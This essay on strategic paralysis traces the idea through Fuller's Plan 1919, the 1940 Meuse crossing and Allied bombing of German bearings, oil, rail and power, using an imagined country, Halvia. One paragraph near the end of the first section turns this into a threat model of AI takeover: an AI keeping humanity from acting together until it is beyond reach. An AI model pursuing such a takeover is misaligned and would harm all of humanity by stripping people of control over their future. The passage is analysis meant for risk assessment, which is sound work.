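# Strategic paralysis: disabling an enemy without destroying it, and what its record implies for AI takeover

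## What it means to paralyze an enemy instead of destroying it

Strategic paralysis means defeating an enemy by making it unable to act as a coordinated whole, while most of its soldiers and civilians stay alive. The attacker targets the leaders, communications, electricity and transport that let a country or an army work together. David Fadok's *John Boyd and John Warden* (1995), a thesis from the US Air Force's school for strategists, traces the idea to Sun Tzu, the ancient Chinese writer on war, who ranked rendering an army helpless without fighting above winning every battle. It entered modern strategy after the First World War, when British and American officers were looking for a way to win without trench warfare. Basil Liddell Hart, a British veteran of that war, wrote that "a strategist should think in terms of paralysing, not of killing."

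Suppose a country called Halvia has three million people, an army of 40,000, and only one deep-water port, which a larger neighbor wants. The army's eight brigades sit in barracks along the eastern border. The president and the general staff (the officers who plan and direct the army's operations) work in the capital, and their orders reach the brigades through one military telephone exchange. One power station supplies most of the country's electricity. One rail bridge joins the east to the coast, where the port is.

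### Destroying, exhausting, disabling

Hans Delbrück, a German military historian, recognized two traditional strategies, annihilation, which aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces, and attrition, which aims to exhaust them. In a strategy of attrition, the commander chooses between battle and maneuver as circumstances change. Against Halvia, annihilation would mean crossing the eastern border and destroying the eight brigades in battle. Attrition might mean years of raids, sieges and occasional battles until Halvia's government tired of the war.

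Fadok argues that paralysis is a third type of warfare. It seeks a quick decision, as annihilation does, but it bypasses the enemy's forces and attacks what sustains and controls them. In one night the neighbor would destroy the general staff's headquarters, the exchange, the power station and the bridge. The next morning nearly all of the 40,000 soldiers would be alive and armed in their barracks, but they would have no orders, no idea what was happening and no train west. Meanwhile, a few thousand of the neighbor's troops would be landing at the port.

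The distinction between disabling and destroying is less clear than this suggests. People die in the headquarters, and Fadok accepts this. He writes that the intent is nonlethal, which allows for destruction and deaths but not for seeking more of them than necessary. Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist of war, defined destroying a fighting force as putting it in a condition in which it can no longer carry on the fight, and Halvia's stranded brigades arguably meet that definition. The practical difference is that, unlike an annihilated army, they can fight again once communications are restored.

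### Disabling, coercing, controlling

An attacker can also try to change the enemy's mind. Thomas Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966) distinguishes brute force, which takes or holds something regardless of what the opponent wants, from coercion, which relies on the opponent's wish to avoid further harm. Schelling counted disabling an enemy as brute force. Coercion works only if the victim understands the demand, believes that complying will stop the harm, and is able to comply.

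That last condition makes it hard to paralyze and coerce an enemy at once. If the strike has cut Halvia's president off from the brigades, the president cannot order them to stop fighting, even after deciding to surrender.

Controlling Halvia is a further step. "Brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration," Schelling wrote. In his example from unarmed combat, a blow can disable a man, but getting him to jail takes a hold that makes him walk there on his own legs. The neighbor can land at an undefended port without anyone's help, but blowing up a telephone exchange won't get Halvia's dockworkers to load ships or its parliament to sign away the coast. For that, the neighbor needs threats, bargains or an administration of its own.

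One bomb can both coerce an enemy and disable it. Schelling noted that the early raids on London in 1940 were pure violence to the people beneath them but a cause of inefficiency to Churchill's government, because they disrupted transport and made people late for work. Destroying Halvia's power station likewise hurts families in cold apartments and silences the general staff's radios. Whether the attack is coercion or disablement depends on whose behavior the attacker is counting on.

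### Pape's four kinds of coercive bombing

The political scientist Robert Pape (1996), in *Bombing to Win*, studied when bombing makes governments give in. Heather Venable and Sebastian Lukasik, two historians at the US Air Force's staff college, set out his four categories in *‘Bombing to Win’ at 25* (2021), and each is easy to picture in Halvia:

- **Punishment** hurts civilians or the economy so that the government gives in to stop the pain. The neighbor bombs Halvia's cities.
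- **Risk** works on the same fear by degrees. The neighbor bombs one district, waits, and lets the government think about the next.
- **Denial** defeats the military plan, so that further resistance cannot achieve its aim. The neighbor bombs the brigades, their fuel and the roads to the coast until the generals conclude that they cannot hold the port.
- **Decapitation** attacks leaders and their communications so that the organization below them cannot act. The neighbor bombs the president's office, the headquarters and the exchange.

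Decapitation comes closest to strategic paralysis, but it is a choice of targets, while paralysis is a condition of the enemy that an attacker might also bring about by striking power stations and bridges. Not everyone who attacks leaders is relying on paralysis, either. Hinman (2002), in *The Politics of Coercion*, describes a version in which the enemy leader, fearing for his life and his regime, accepts the attacker's demands. That leader has to survive the attack and keep enough authority to enforce the concession.

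Decapitation is also hard to distinguish from denial. Venable and Lukasik object that military leadership is itself a kind of fielded force, and Halvia's general staff would belong on the target list for either strategy.

Pape's results are discouraging for paralysis, but they do not settle whether it works. In *Hammer and Anvil* (2022), Pape reviews 40 air campaigns from the First World War to 1991 and reports that when coercion worked, it most often worked by denial. Punishment rarely if ever succeeded, and decapitation rarely won political concessions unless it was combined with more effective tools. But he counted only concessions made before complete military defeat. Venable and Lukasik point out that the bombing of Germany in 1945 failed by that standard, because Allied armies had to fight all the way to Berlin, even if the bombing made their fight much easier. If Halvia's army sat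 helpless while the neighbor took the port, the strike would have worked as paralysis even if Halvia's government never conceded anything and the strike therefore failed as coercion. Testing whether paralysis works therefore requires evidence about what the victims could still do, as well as what they agreed to.

### What the attacker has to hit

Command and control means the people, procedures and communications by which leaders learn what is happening and direct their forces. In Halvia it includes the president, the general staff, the brigade officers who report upward, the standing orders in their safes and the telephone exchange. The exchange, the headquarters, the power station and the bridge are all nodes, or elements of a network. A node is vital only if nothing else can do its job well enough, and an attacker may not be able to tell from a map whether that is so.

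Military planners often call the most important target the center of gravity, a term from Clausewitz whose meaning strategists have never agreed on. It usually means the source of strength on which an enemy's power to resist depends. Echevarria (2012), in *Clausewitz's Center of Gravity Legacy*, shows that each of the American armed services interpreted the term to suit its own way of fighting; airpower theorists took it to mean key nodes whose loss would cause strategic paralysis. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, identified three Iraqi centers of gravity, while his air commander, Charles Horner, identified twelve.

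*Clausewitz's Center of Gravity*, a monograph from the US Army War College, instead defines the center of gravity as the one element that holds the rest of the structure together, not as a kind of strength. If Halvia's center of gravity is its main source of strength, it is probably the eight brigades, and the neighbor would have to annihilate them after all. If it is whatever holds the country's defense together, it could be the general staff. It could also be the soldiers' loyalty to the president, which can't be bombed.

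Fadok also distinguishes paralysis of the mind from paralysis of the body. He associates the first with John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who wanted to make events move faster than the enemy could understand them, and the second with John Warden, an air force colonel who wanted to strike the physical parts of the enemy's system at the same time. If Halvia's generals suffer the first kind, the exchange may still work perfectly, but the staff receives a flood of reports, some false and some hours old, and sends its reserves toward a landing that is not happening. When paralysis strikes the body, the staff may understand the situation exactly but have no means of telling anyone, and this is the only one of the two problems that a spare exchange would fix.

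Fadok treats both as ways to collapse the enemy's will. This additional claim needs its own evidence, because people who cannot act together may still be unwilling to give up. Olsen's definition of "systemic paralysis" in *Airpower Reborn* requires only an attack on the enemy's entire system that prevents effective resistance. The neighbor would still get what it came for even if some Halvian soldiers kept shooting.

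### The paralysis argument

Taken apart, the case for winning this way has five premises:

1. The enemy depends on few vital points.
2. The attacker can find and hit them almost at once.
3. Damage there stops the whole from acting.
4. The stoppage outlasts repair and adaptation.
5. The attacker can turn the interval into a lasting result.

If all five hold, the attacker can defeat the enemy while leaving most of its forces and people intact, but this conclusion doesn't follow if any one of them is false.

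The neighbor's plan depends first on a short list of targets. Halvia may be less centralized than it looks on paper. If every brigade has its own generators, fuel and radio link to the capital, and a second rail line runs through the hills, four explosions won't be enough and the neighbor will face hundreds of targets. Fadok concedes that an enemy may have no vulnerable center, because its system has too many spares or recovers too easily.

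The attack can also fail when the target list is short, if the neighbor cannot work through it in time. The general staff may have moved into a school basement the week before, so the bombs fall on an empty headquarters. Or the aircraft may destroy the bridge on Monday but not reach the telephone exchange until Thursday, after the staff has switched to couriers and the brigades nearest the coast are already on the road.

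Premise 3 can fail even after a perfect strike. Suppose each brigade commander holds a sealed order to march on the port if it is attacked and contact with the capital is lost. This is delegated authority, permission given in advance to act without orders from above. If the port is attacked, the loss of the exchange then becomes the signal to march. Echevarria compares a similar danger to a spider whose legs continue to strike after it is dead. He also thinks looking for a center of gravity is rarely worthwhile unless a blow to one part of the enemy will have the same effect on the rest, which is not the case when the enemy is fragmented or decentralized.

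Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how long the stoppage lasts. Suppose the neighbor needs four days to land its troops and dig in around the port. If Halvia's engineers put a temporary bridge across the river and deputies take over the dead generals' work within two days, the brigades arrive in the middle of the landing. If this takes ten days, they arrive to find a fortified port. So whether a stoppage is long enough depends on what the attacker means to do with it.

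Finally, the neighbor may have no way to exploit the paralysis. Suppose it has sent aircraft but no landing force, expecting Halvia to give up. Two weeks later the power is back on, Halvia's army has lost almost nobody, and its government has lost some buildings and has a new grievance. For this reason, Pape argues that air power works best as a hammer with a ground army as the anvil. Enemy troops must mass to stop the army, which exposes them to aircraft, and if they scatter to escape the aircraft, they can't stop the army. Hinman also worries that if attacks spare the enemy's ground forces, those forces can threaten their neighbors again after the war.

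The risk of failure also compounds across the five premises. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, all five would hold only about one time in three. A strike that falls short can still be worth making. Halvia's army fights worse after two days without telephones, which helps a neighbor that was going to invade anyway. But the neighbor still has to fight the brigades, as it would in any ordinary campaign that opened well.

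The same argument matters for AI risk because an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain power over humanity's future against human wishes, would not require killing everyone. An AI that wanted humans out of its way might only need to keep them from acting together until it was beyond their reach. Billions of people could survive and still, like Halvia's brigades, be numerous and armed but unable to agree on what was happening or what to do about it. Humanity would then be the enemy in all five premises, with far more people, places and improvised ways of coping than Halvia has. If the AI still relied on human workers to run power stations and make computer chips, disabling people would not be enough, because it would also need their collaboration.

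## Striking an army's command: Fuller, Liddell Hart and France in 1940

In May 1918, J.F.C. Fuller, a staff officer in the British Tank Corps, finished what Fadok considers perhaps the first modern plan for paralyzing an enemy. German offensives had driven the British and French back that spring. As Venable (2020) recounts in *Paralysis in Peer Conflict*, Fuller concluded that the Allied armies had retreated mainly because their leaders had become paralyzed. He wanted to paralyze the German leaders in the same way in the campaign expected in 1919.

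Fuller later compared killing, wounding and capturing an army's soldiers to giving a man a succession of slight wounds until he bleeds to death. He compared destroying the army's power of command to shooting the man through the brain. He called the first body warfare and the second brain warfare. The comparison assumes that an army's command is in one place and that no other part of the army can take over its work.

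### The plan for 1919

Fuller's figures, which the game designer John Gorkowski reproduces in *Designing Plan 1919*, cover an attack on 50 miles of front. The tanks and aircraft would act in three steps:

1. Fast medium tanks drive past the trenches to the German headquarters, while aircraft bomb the supply and road centers behind the front. Fuller assigned 20 tanks to each army group, army and corps headquarters and five to each division's.
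2. Heavy tanks, infantry and artillery then attack the front itself, aiming for the belt of German guns some 10,000 yards deep. The first two waves each have one heavy tank for every 100 yards.
3. More medium tanks, with cavalry and infantry in trucks, chase the retreating Germans so that they cannot form a new line.

Fuller's new idea was the order of the first two steps. Armies had been destroying soldiers and hoping that disorganization would follow. Fuller wanted the German soldiers to be leaderless before the main attack reached them. He also wanted the German telephone and telegraph lines left alone, because bad news would travel along them and spread panic. In the imaginary war against Halvia, the neighbor bombed the telephone exchange to keep orders from getting out. Fuller expected to gain more by letting frightened staffs send orders and reports.

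Fuller's plan still depended heavily on ordinary fighting. It assigned 790 tanks to hunt the 92 headquarters that made up the German "brain". He wanted nearly 5,000 tanks altogether, so more than five in six were for breaking the front, protecting the flanks and pursuing the beaten army. He never treated the "shot through the brain" as enough to win by itself.

Nobody tried the plan, because Germany signed an armistice in November 1918. The British could not have carried it out that year anyway, because it needed a tank that could reach 20 miles per hour, almost three times the speed of their fastest tank. According to History of War's *Medium D tank*, the designers had only built a full-size wooden mock-up when the war ended. The German offensives that had inspired Fuller were also a discouraging precedent. Venable points out that the Germans suffered 239,000 casualties in them, only 9,000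 fewer than the British and French. The offensives also left the Germans holding a longer front, open to attack from the side. Any paralysis they caused among Allied commanders wore off before Germany could use it to win the war.

### Indirect approach and deep operations

Basil Liddell Hart thought an attacker could paralyze a commander without going near his headquarters. He called this dislocation and explained it in a chapter reprinted in *Strategic Studies* (Mahnken and Maiolo, 2008). An attacker dislocates an army physically by forcing it to change front suddenly, splitting it, endangering its supplies or threatening its line of retreat. A move toward the enemy's rear tends to do several of these at once. The enemy commander then feels trapped, which is the psychological half of dislocation. A frontal attack has the opposite effect because it pushes the defenders back onto their own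 reserves and supplies.

An army that has been outflanked may simply turn to face the new direction. Liddell Hart therefore wanted the attacker to first use a threat or deception to draw the enemy's forces apart and commit them elsewhere, which he called distraction. This affects whether the enemy can recover, because a commander who has already sent away his reserves has little left to repair the front with. Liddell Hart also wrote that large, complex armies suffer most because they depend heavily on their supply lines, while a small army that takes its food from the countryside can ignore a threat to the roads behind it.

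The historian Brian Holden Reid, in an essay in the same collection, argues that Fuller and Liddell Hart, who are often treated as a pair, disagreed fundamentally. In his reading, Fuller thought armies had to fight battles to paralyze an enemy, while Liddell Hart wanted to avoid battle by maneuver. Fuller insisted that part of the attacking army had to pin the enemy's front in place while the rest went around it. He told Liddell Hart in 1929 that the indirect approach was "a necessary evil". If he had a pistol and met a ruffian without one, Fuller said, he would go straight at him, but if both had knives, he would probably look for another way.

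Soviet officers, among them Vladimir Triandafillov and Mikhail Tukhachevsky, developed the theory of deep operations in the 1920s and 1930s. They doubted that one blow could finish a large modern army, which would bring up reserves and build another front, so they planned to strike the whole depth of the defense at once. Infantry, artillery and tanks would break the front while aircraft attacked the reserves, headquarters and railways behind it. Tank formations held in reserve would drive through the gap, and another operation would follow before the enemy recovered. Fuller had expected mechanized armies to stay small, but the Soviet theory called for large forces. It also treated paralysis as temporary, so the attacker had to keep renewing it. Even then, the Red Army had to beat a strong enemy before it could advance far. Reid notes that it made its longest advances only after it had defeated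 the German offensive at Kursk in 1943.

### The Meuse, May 1940

The campaign in France is the best case for all three theories. Germany invaded the Netherlands and Belgium on 10 May 1940, and three French armies and most of the British force moved north to meet the attack. Meanwhile, seven German armored divisions came through the Ardennes, a hilly forest where the Allies did not expect the main attack, and reached the river Meuse. In Liddell Hart's terms, the invasion of the Low Countries was the distraction.

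The first soldiers of Erwin Rommel's division crossed to the west bank of the river at Houx, in Belgium, before midnight on 12 May. General Martin, who commanded the French corps there, didn't hear about it until 7 a.m. on 13 May, at least seven hours later, according to Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail*. His superior, General Corap of the Ninth Army, was out of contact at first.

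Farther south, at Sedan, the crossing on 13 May went badly for much of the day. French guns pinned Hermann Balck's infantry regiment in its foxholes. Miskimon writes that the regiment's artillery was stuck in a traffic jam and its boats had arrived without crews. German aircraft kept the French under cover, and Balck's men got across that afternoon. At 7:20 the next morning their corps commander, Heinz Guderian, watched two of his three armored divisions start over the Meuse on one floating bridge while French and British aircraft bombed it.

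The time for the French to counterattack was while most of the German tanks were still waiting to cross a single bridge. General Lafontaine's counterattack at Sedan came late, on the morning of 14 May, and General Flavigny's came even later, on 15 May. Weapons and Warfare attributes the delay partly to the French expectation that they would have time to plug the gap, because breakthroughs in the First World War had always slowed as troops tired and supplies ran short.

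On the night of 14–15 May, Corap ordered his army to leave the Meuse for a line farther west, and the retreat soon became a rout. French command still worked in the sense that an order went out and troops acted on it, but the order made the situation worse. On 15 May Guderian's staff intercepted a message from the French commander-in-chief, Maurice Gamelin, demanding that someone stop the "torrent" of German tanks, though according to Weapons and Warfare the tanks were still few.

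The German command had problems too. On the same night, Guderian's superior, Ewald von Kleist, tried to make him halt and consolidate. Guderian argued until he got another twenty-four hours, and used them to advance 80 kilometers. His tanks reached the Channel on 20 May, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium from the rest of France. Most of the British force escaped by sea from Dunkirk without its heavy equipment, and France signed an armistice on 22 June.

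### How much did paralysis explain?

The French were clearly slow to react in 1940. Historians disagree about how much of the defeat this explains, and it is unclear how much of the delay the Germans caused.

John Boyd later used the campaign as evidence that fast breakthroughs could shatter an enemy's will. A good deal of evidence supports an explanation based on decision-making. The Germans did not have better tanks. By Weapons and Warfare's count, some 1,500 of their 2,600 carried only machine guns or 20 mm cannon, while the vast majority of Allied tanks had at least a 37 mm gun. But German unit commanders could give orders by two-way radio, and all their medium tanks could receive them. German generals also had far more freedom to make decisions than French ones, according to New York Journal of Books' *Blitzkrieg*, a review of Lloyd Clark's history of the campaign. Guderian's advance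 only loosely resembled Fuller's Plan 1919, because he was heading for the coast, not for a list of headquarters. Liddell Hart's account of a thrust into the rear fits him better. Some writers do see Fuller's direct influence, and Theatrum Belli's *À lire les fondations de la science de la guerre* presents Guderian on the riverbank as simply carrying out an updated Plan 1919.

Karl-Heinz Frieser, a German colonel and military historian, rejects the idea that Hitler had a blitzkrieg strategy. In *Blitzkrieg-Legende*, Frieser (2022) argues that German leaders expected to fight for years, as in the First World War, and had arranged their economy and army accordingly. The English edition, *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, describes a campaign that was far from smooth and over which German commanders disagreed. Guderian's quarrel with Kleist fits this account. If Kleist had won it, the French would have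 gained the time they were counting on.

Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940 Accident or Design* questions Frieser's stress on chance, because German tanks had radios on Guderian's orders. The objection is fair. Good preparation helped the Germans use their luck, but that preparation does not show that they had planned the collapse that followed.

Venable goes further than Frieser and doubts paralysis as a general explanation. She thinks most of the campaigns its advocates admire depended on inflicting heavy human and material losses. On France, she cites the historian Ernest May, who emphasized Hitler's willingness to gamble against his generals' advice and the Allies' failure to imagine an attack through the Ardennes. Such a surprise puts the defending army in the wrong place before anyone attacks its command.

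The timing of the French delays helps to distinguish these explanations. Martin's seven-hour wait began on the first night, when the Germans had a foothold across the river but had not yet broken through, so the shock of a breakthrough can't account for it. French reporting was already slow, and under French doctrine commanders expected to have days to prepare a response. Corap's order to withdraw is better evidence for paralysis as Fuller and Boyd understood it, because he gave it in alarm at what Rommel and Guderian had done. The German attack therefore seems to have further slowed a command that was already slow. Reid similarly judges that from 1939 to 1941 the German "war of nerves" worked mainly against badly organized countries whose morale was already vulnerable.

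That limits how far 1940 supports the third premise of the paralysis argument, that damage at a few vital points stops the whole from acting. The French defeat shows that an army can lose the ability to act together while most of its soldiers are still alive. It is much weaker evidence that an attacker can do this to an army whose units report quickly and whose junior officers can act without waiting for orders.

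### An army on the spot

On either reading, the Germans had an army in the right place. The day between Lafontaine's counterattack and Flavigny's mattered because German tanks were crossing the river. If Germany had sent only bombers, French headquarters could have spent 14 May in confusion, sorted out the reports by the end of the week and still had an unbroken front on the Meuse. Frieser's definition of blitzkrieg ends with encircling the enemy. Even Liddell Hart, who called 1940 the most striking recent example of his theory, listed it among the cases where an attacker destroyed armed forces economically, by making them surrender. France strongly supports the fifth premise, that the attacker can turn the interval into a lasting result, but the German army produced that result.

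The effect did not extend to Britain, because German tanks could not cross the Channel. Britain had lost its main ally and most of its army's heavy equipment, but its government fought on. Reid takes this as reason to question whether strategic paralysis works against a determined opponent. In the Soviet Union the next year, the German army could reach its opponent, and it encircled huge Soviet forces. Fuller had assumed that encircled troops would rarely resist, but those around Minsk and Białystok fought stubbornly and made desperate attempts to break out.

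The desert war tested Fuller's theory more closely, because its small mechanized armies and open ground came nearest to the conditions he had described. On 23 November 1941, in Libya, a German armored division charged the unsupported infantry of a South African brigade. Fuller had expected infantry to panic at the sight of tanks, but the South Africans did not. They lost 3,400 men, but the Germans lost 72 of their 162 tanks.

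The next day Rommel drove deep into the British rear to unnerve the opposing commander, Alan Cunningham. He caused chaos there, and Cunningham nearly died when his aircraft took off under attack. Yet the thrust did very little damage and soon broke up into uncoordinated actions. The British fighting units held their positions on Rommel's flanks and recovered at the point where Fuller had predicted the greatest panic. Cunningham's superior, Claude Auchinleck, refused to call off the offensive and replaced Cunningham with another general, and Rommel eventually had to retreat.

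## Bombing an economy's vital points: interwar theory and the Second World War

Fuller's tanks had to break through an army before they could reach its commanders. Aircraft could fly over the army, so between the wars several theorists proposed bombing the cities and factories behind it. They disagreed about which targets would end a war.

Giulio Douhet, an Italian general who published *The Command of the Air* in 1921, expected a bombing offensive to win by breaking civilian morale. His targets included factories, shops, public and private buildings and some residential districts, and he gave little guidance on how to choose among them. In Pape's terms this is punishment, which doesn't require paralysis.

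The instructors at the US Army's Air Corps Tactical School also thought that wars ended when civilians lost the will to go on, but they wanted to break that will by stopping the economy. *Warden and the Air Corps Tactical School* (West 1999) reports that some of them found direct attacks on civilians repugnant, and inefficient because the effects were temporary. Their alternative, the industrial web theory, held that a modern economy is so specialized that bombers can stop all of it by destroying a few connected industries. Muir Fairchild, one of the instructors, taught in 1939 that the economy depended on the "continued functioning of each one of its individual elements." In *Vital and Vulnerable*, he expected attacks on a fairly small number of targets to paralyze both the economy and society. John Warden's theory of the 1990s closely resembles the school's.

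### A practice attack on New York

The Air Corps could not officially advocate bombing nonmilitary targets except as part of a defensive plan, as Faber explains in a history of the interwar air arm. An imagined attack on the United States was therefore a convenient way to teach the theory. Three-quarters of American factories lay in a triangle between Chicago, the Chesapeake Bay and Portland, Maine. Harold George, who led the school's bomber enthusiasts, expected an invader to bomb the railways, refineries and electric power in this area, and to attack the water supply only as a last resort.

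*Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems* (Griffith, 1994) describes the school's most detailed example, from about 1938. New York City had 26 steam power plants for general use and eight more that ran only the transit system. Two outside sources could provide reserve power, but it reached customers through the same plants, so bombing the plants would cut it off too. The instructors predicted that subways and elevators would stop, failed traffic signals would make driving difficult, and ships would be unable to unload at the port. The water supply would falter and the risk of fire would rise. They calculated that 100 bombs would destroy three-quarters of the generating capacity in the whole Northeast.

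They had found a real bottleneck in New York, but they said much more about civilian hardship than about weapons. Griffith notes that the example covered manufacturing only in general terms and did not state the last step, the enemy's surrender. George's colleague Robert Webster argued only that "there must be some limit to this endurance."

### Cities and morale

The British came closer to testing Douhet's idea. Early in the war the Royal Air Force tried to hit particular factories, but German defenses shot down too many of its bombers by day, and at night its crews could not reliably find anything smaller than a town. So it turned to bombing whole cities. In July and August 1943 its raids on Hamburg destroyed about a third of the city's houses and killed tens of thousands of people. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, told Hitler that more such raids might end the war quickly.

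The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), a team of American civilians and officers who collected German records and questioned thousands of Germans, found that bombing lowered morale. People lost faith in victory and in their leaders, and wanted above all for the war to end. But they largely kept working, under a police state where they could not vote to end the war.

Newer research suggests that the bombing had more political effect than this. Harrison and Voth (2025), in *War of attrition*, cite data in which resistance in German towns was more than twice as likely to start in a month with bombing as in one without (17.6 percent against 7.6 percent). But never enough Germans resisted to overthrow the regime.

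### Schweinfurt

The Americans still meant to hit particular industries by daylight, and in 1943 they chose ball bearings, which reduce friction in engines, vehicles and many other machines. Plants around the town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's supply. According to a monograph from the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute, the plan could work only if the war effort depended on bearings, Germany could not easily replace them, and the bombers could hit the places that made and stored them.

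On August 17, 1943, a force of 200 B-17 bombers attacked and lost 36 planes. Output in September was 35 percent of its level before the raid. On October 14, 228 bombers went back, flying beyond the range of their fighter escorts. German fighters and antiaircraft guns destroyed 62 of them and damaged another 138. No air force could go on losing more than a quarter of its bombers on each raid, and the next attack on the town came four months later.

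Germany used the time to put the industry under an official with first claim on men and materials, who began to disperse it. The bombs had damaged buildings much more than machine tools, which made repairs easier. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing, factories drew on large stocks, and Germany bought some bearings from neutral Sweden. By the autumn of 1944, output had returned to its old level. The Survey found no evidence that the raids had measurably affected essential war production.

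Bearings were in short supply for a while, and some factories sent motorcycle messengers to Schweinfurt to fetch them by the case. Heavy raids every few weeks might have done more, but the Americans could not have kept them up in 1943.

### Essential uses, not essential goods

Mancur Olson, an American economist, argued in 1962 that the planners had misunderstood what makes an industry vital. According to an essay about his work on the economics site VoxEU, Olson held that no good is essential in itself, though some of its uses are. The damage from a shortage therefore depends on how hard it is to do without the good in its least important uses. Many of Germany's ball bearings were in machines that could have run on plain bearings, which have no balls or rollers.

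Suppose Halvia's factories use 100 crates of ball bearings a month. Thirty of these crates go into aircraft engines, which can't use any other kind of bearing. The other 70 go into machines that could use plain bearings instead, with ten extra hours of work for each crate replaced. The neighbor's bombers then cut the supply to 50 crates.

Halvia sends 30 crates to the engine factories and 20 to other users, and replaces the missing 50 with plain bearings. The substitution takes 500 hours of work a month, but engine production doesn't fall. A planner who assumed that every product needs a fixed amount of ball bearings would have expected it to halve. Engine production falls only when the supply drops below 30 crates. At 15 crates, Halvia can build only half as many engines, though a reserve of 60 crates would cover the gap for four months.

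American target planners had used models much like the first planner's, in which inputs and outputs stay in fixed proportion. Evidence from German towns supports Olson. Harrison (2020), in *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy*, describes a British survey that compared 21 heavily bombed towns with 14 that had largely escaped bombing, using monthly figures from April 1943 to June 1944. Total output was 13.7 percent lower in the bombed towns than in the others. War production was only 6 percent lower, and the loss shrank over time as the Germans learned to shift the damage onto civilian industry.

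Olson did not think an economy could always adapt. Substitution works best when the country is rich, and so has many unimportant uses to give up, and when the attacker has cut off only part of the supply.

### Oil

Olson used German oil as his example of substitution reaching its limit. Germany was already replacing the oil it lacked with fuel that synthetic plants made from coal. Thirteen of these plants, with a small contribution from three new ones, made all of its aviation gasoline.

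By the spring of 1944 the bombers could reach them, because long-range fighters now escorted the bombers and had worn down the German fighter force in combat. Attacks on aircraft factories had not stopped the supply of new planes. American bombers dropped 3,636 tons of bombs on those factories in the last week of February, yet the German air force accepted more new aircraft in March than in January. It could not replace its experienced pilots as easily.

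The first attack on the synthetic fuel plants came on May 12. They had been making an average of 316,000 tons a month, but made 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. Their output of aviation gasoline fell from 175,000 tons in April to 30,000 in July and 5,000 in September.

Germany put as many as 350,000 people to work repairing, dispersing and rebuilding the plants. Leuna, the largest, was partly working again about ten days after the first raid. But unlike at Schweinfurt, the bombers kept coming back. They hit Leuna again on May 28, and by early July it had recovered to 75 percent of capacity. A raid on July 7 shut it down, and it restarted two days later. After another raid on July 20, restarting took three days. The Allies attacked Leuna 22 times, dropping 18,328 tons of bombs over a year, and held it to an average of 9 percent of capacity.

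The damage also spread through connected industries, as the school had predicted. Germany's largest synthetic rubber plant lost its production because it depended on hydrogen from Leuna. The oil plants were also the main source of nitrogen for explosives and fertilizer. Monthly nitrogen output fell from about 75,000 tons to 20,000 during 1944, and munitions makers began filling out their explosives with rock salt.

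The German armed forces kept operating on fuel stocks for about six months. Over the summer, fuel shortages cut pilot training and slowed the movement of tank divisions. In December Germany attacked in the Ardennes without enough fuel and counted on capturing Allied supplies.

### Railways and canals

Some Allied planners had looked for vital points in the connections between places rather than between products. The German economy ran on coal, which traveled by rail and canal. From September 1944, Allied aircraft attacked rail yards, bridges, lines and trains across western Germany. Weekly freight car loadings fell from about 900,000 in mid-August to 550,000 in late December and 214,000 in early March. On September 23, bombing closed the canals that linked the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, to the north coast and central Germany.

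The British survey team compared 31 railway districts during 1944. The 23 that had come under heavy air attack accounted for the whole decline in traffic, while the other eight kept working as before. Arms production fell a month or two after railway traffic did.

Until then, German arms production had kept growing despite the bombing. It more than tripled between early 1942 and the summer of 1944, although the official index overstated Speer's success by emphasizing big weapons and ignoring a decline in quality. Harrison and Voth compare actual production with an estimate of what German factories could have made, after allowing for lost territory. Their index sets the monthly average for January and February 1942 at 100.

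| Period | Bombs on economic targets, tons per quarter | Of which on transport | Shortfall in arms production, index points per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1941 to March 1943 | 7,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| April 1943 to June 1944 | 81,000 | 27,000 | 16 |
| July 1944 to March 1945 | 285,000 | 113,000 | 123 |

Harrison and Voth offer this as a conjecture, and the figures cannot isolate the effect of the transport attacks from that of other Allied bombing. But the figures fit Olson's account well. Germany absorbed the early damage with little loss of arms production, but eventually had nothing left to sacrifice to protect that production.

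Even on the railways, the most important uses lasted longest. Military trains had priority, and the army still managed to assemble its troops for the Ardennes offensive by rail. Monthly production of tanks and other armored vehicles reached its wartime peak of 1,854 in December 1944, three months after the heavy attacks on transport began.

### The power plants nobody bombed

Defenders of the school can object that the Allies never attacked electric power in earnest. Four former instructors had made it the first industrial target in an August 1941 American plan for the air war against Germany. They estimated that destroying 50 power plants would eliminate about 40 percent of German generating capacity. By 1943 a committee advising the commander of the Army Air Forces had dropped electric power to thirteenth on the target list, partly because it believed that the German grid could easily switch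 power between regions. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey later found this belief wrong. German officials had known how vulnerable the system was and, according to their secret minutes, feared that the Allies would find out.

The 1941 planners expected that about 17 hits would destroy a plant measuring 500 feet by 300. In practice, only about a fifth of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. If those bombs were spread evenly over that circle, about one in a hundred of all the bombs dropped would have hit the plant, so 17 hits would have taken about 1,800 bombs. Attacking 50 plants this way with 1,000-pound bombs would have taken about 45,000 tons. The school's estimate of 100 bombs for most of the Northeast's generating capacity was therefore far too low. But 45,000 tons is less than 2 percent of the 2.7 million tons that the Allies dropped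 in the European war, so by the middle of 1944 they could have attacked the plants several times over.

It is less clear that the attack would have paralyzed Germany. The Survey calculated that the Allies would have had to destroy 95 plants to eliminate just over half of Germany's generating capacity. Germany could also have rationed the remaining power. The committee's own specialists estimated that hitting 29 targets in the Rhine-Ruhr area would cut generating capacity there by 57 percent, but they expected the iron and steel industry to keep 63 percent of its normal supply and coal mining to continue almost unaffected, while civilians and less important industries went short.

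Griffith, who also studied attacks on electric power in Japan, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq, concludes that such attacks make sense only for slowing arms production in a war of attrition against a country without outside help. Germany in 1944 fits that description fairly well. The Survey may therefore be right that bombing the power plants would have seriously hurt German arms production, but this would have fallen far short of the quick collapse the school had in mind.

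### Time, tonnage and armies

Oil comes closest to satisfying the first premise of the paralysis argument, that the enemy depends on few vital points. Sixteen plants made all of Germany's aviation gasoline, for which it had no substitute. Schweinfurt was an even more concentrated target, but Germany could manage without much of what it made. The railways were vital, but they had so many yards, bridges and lines that disabling them took more than a third of all the bombs dropped on economic targets.

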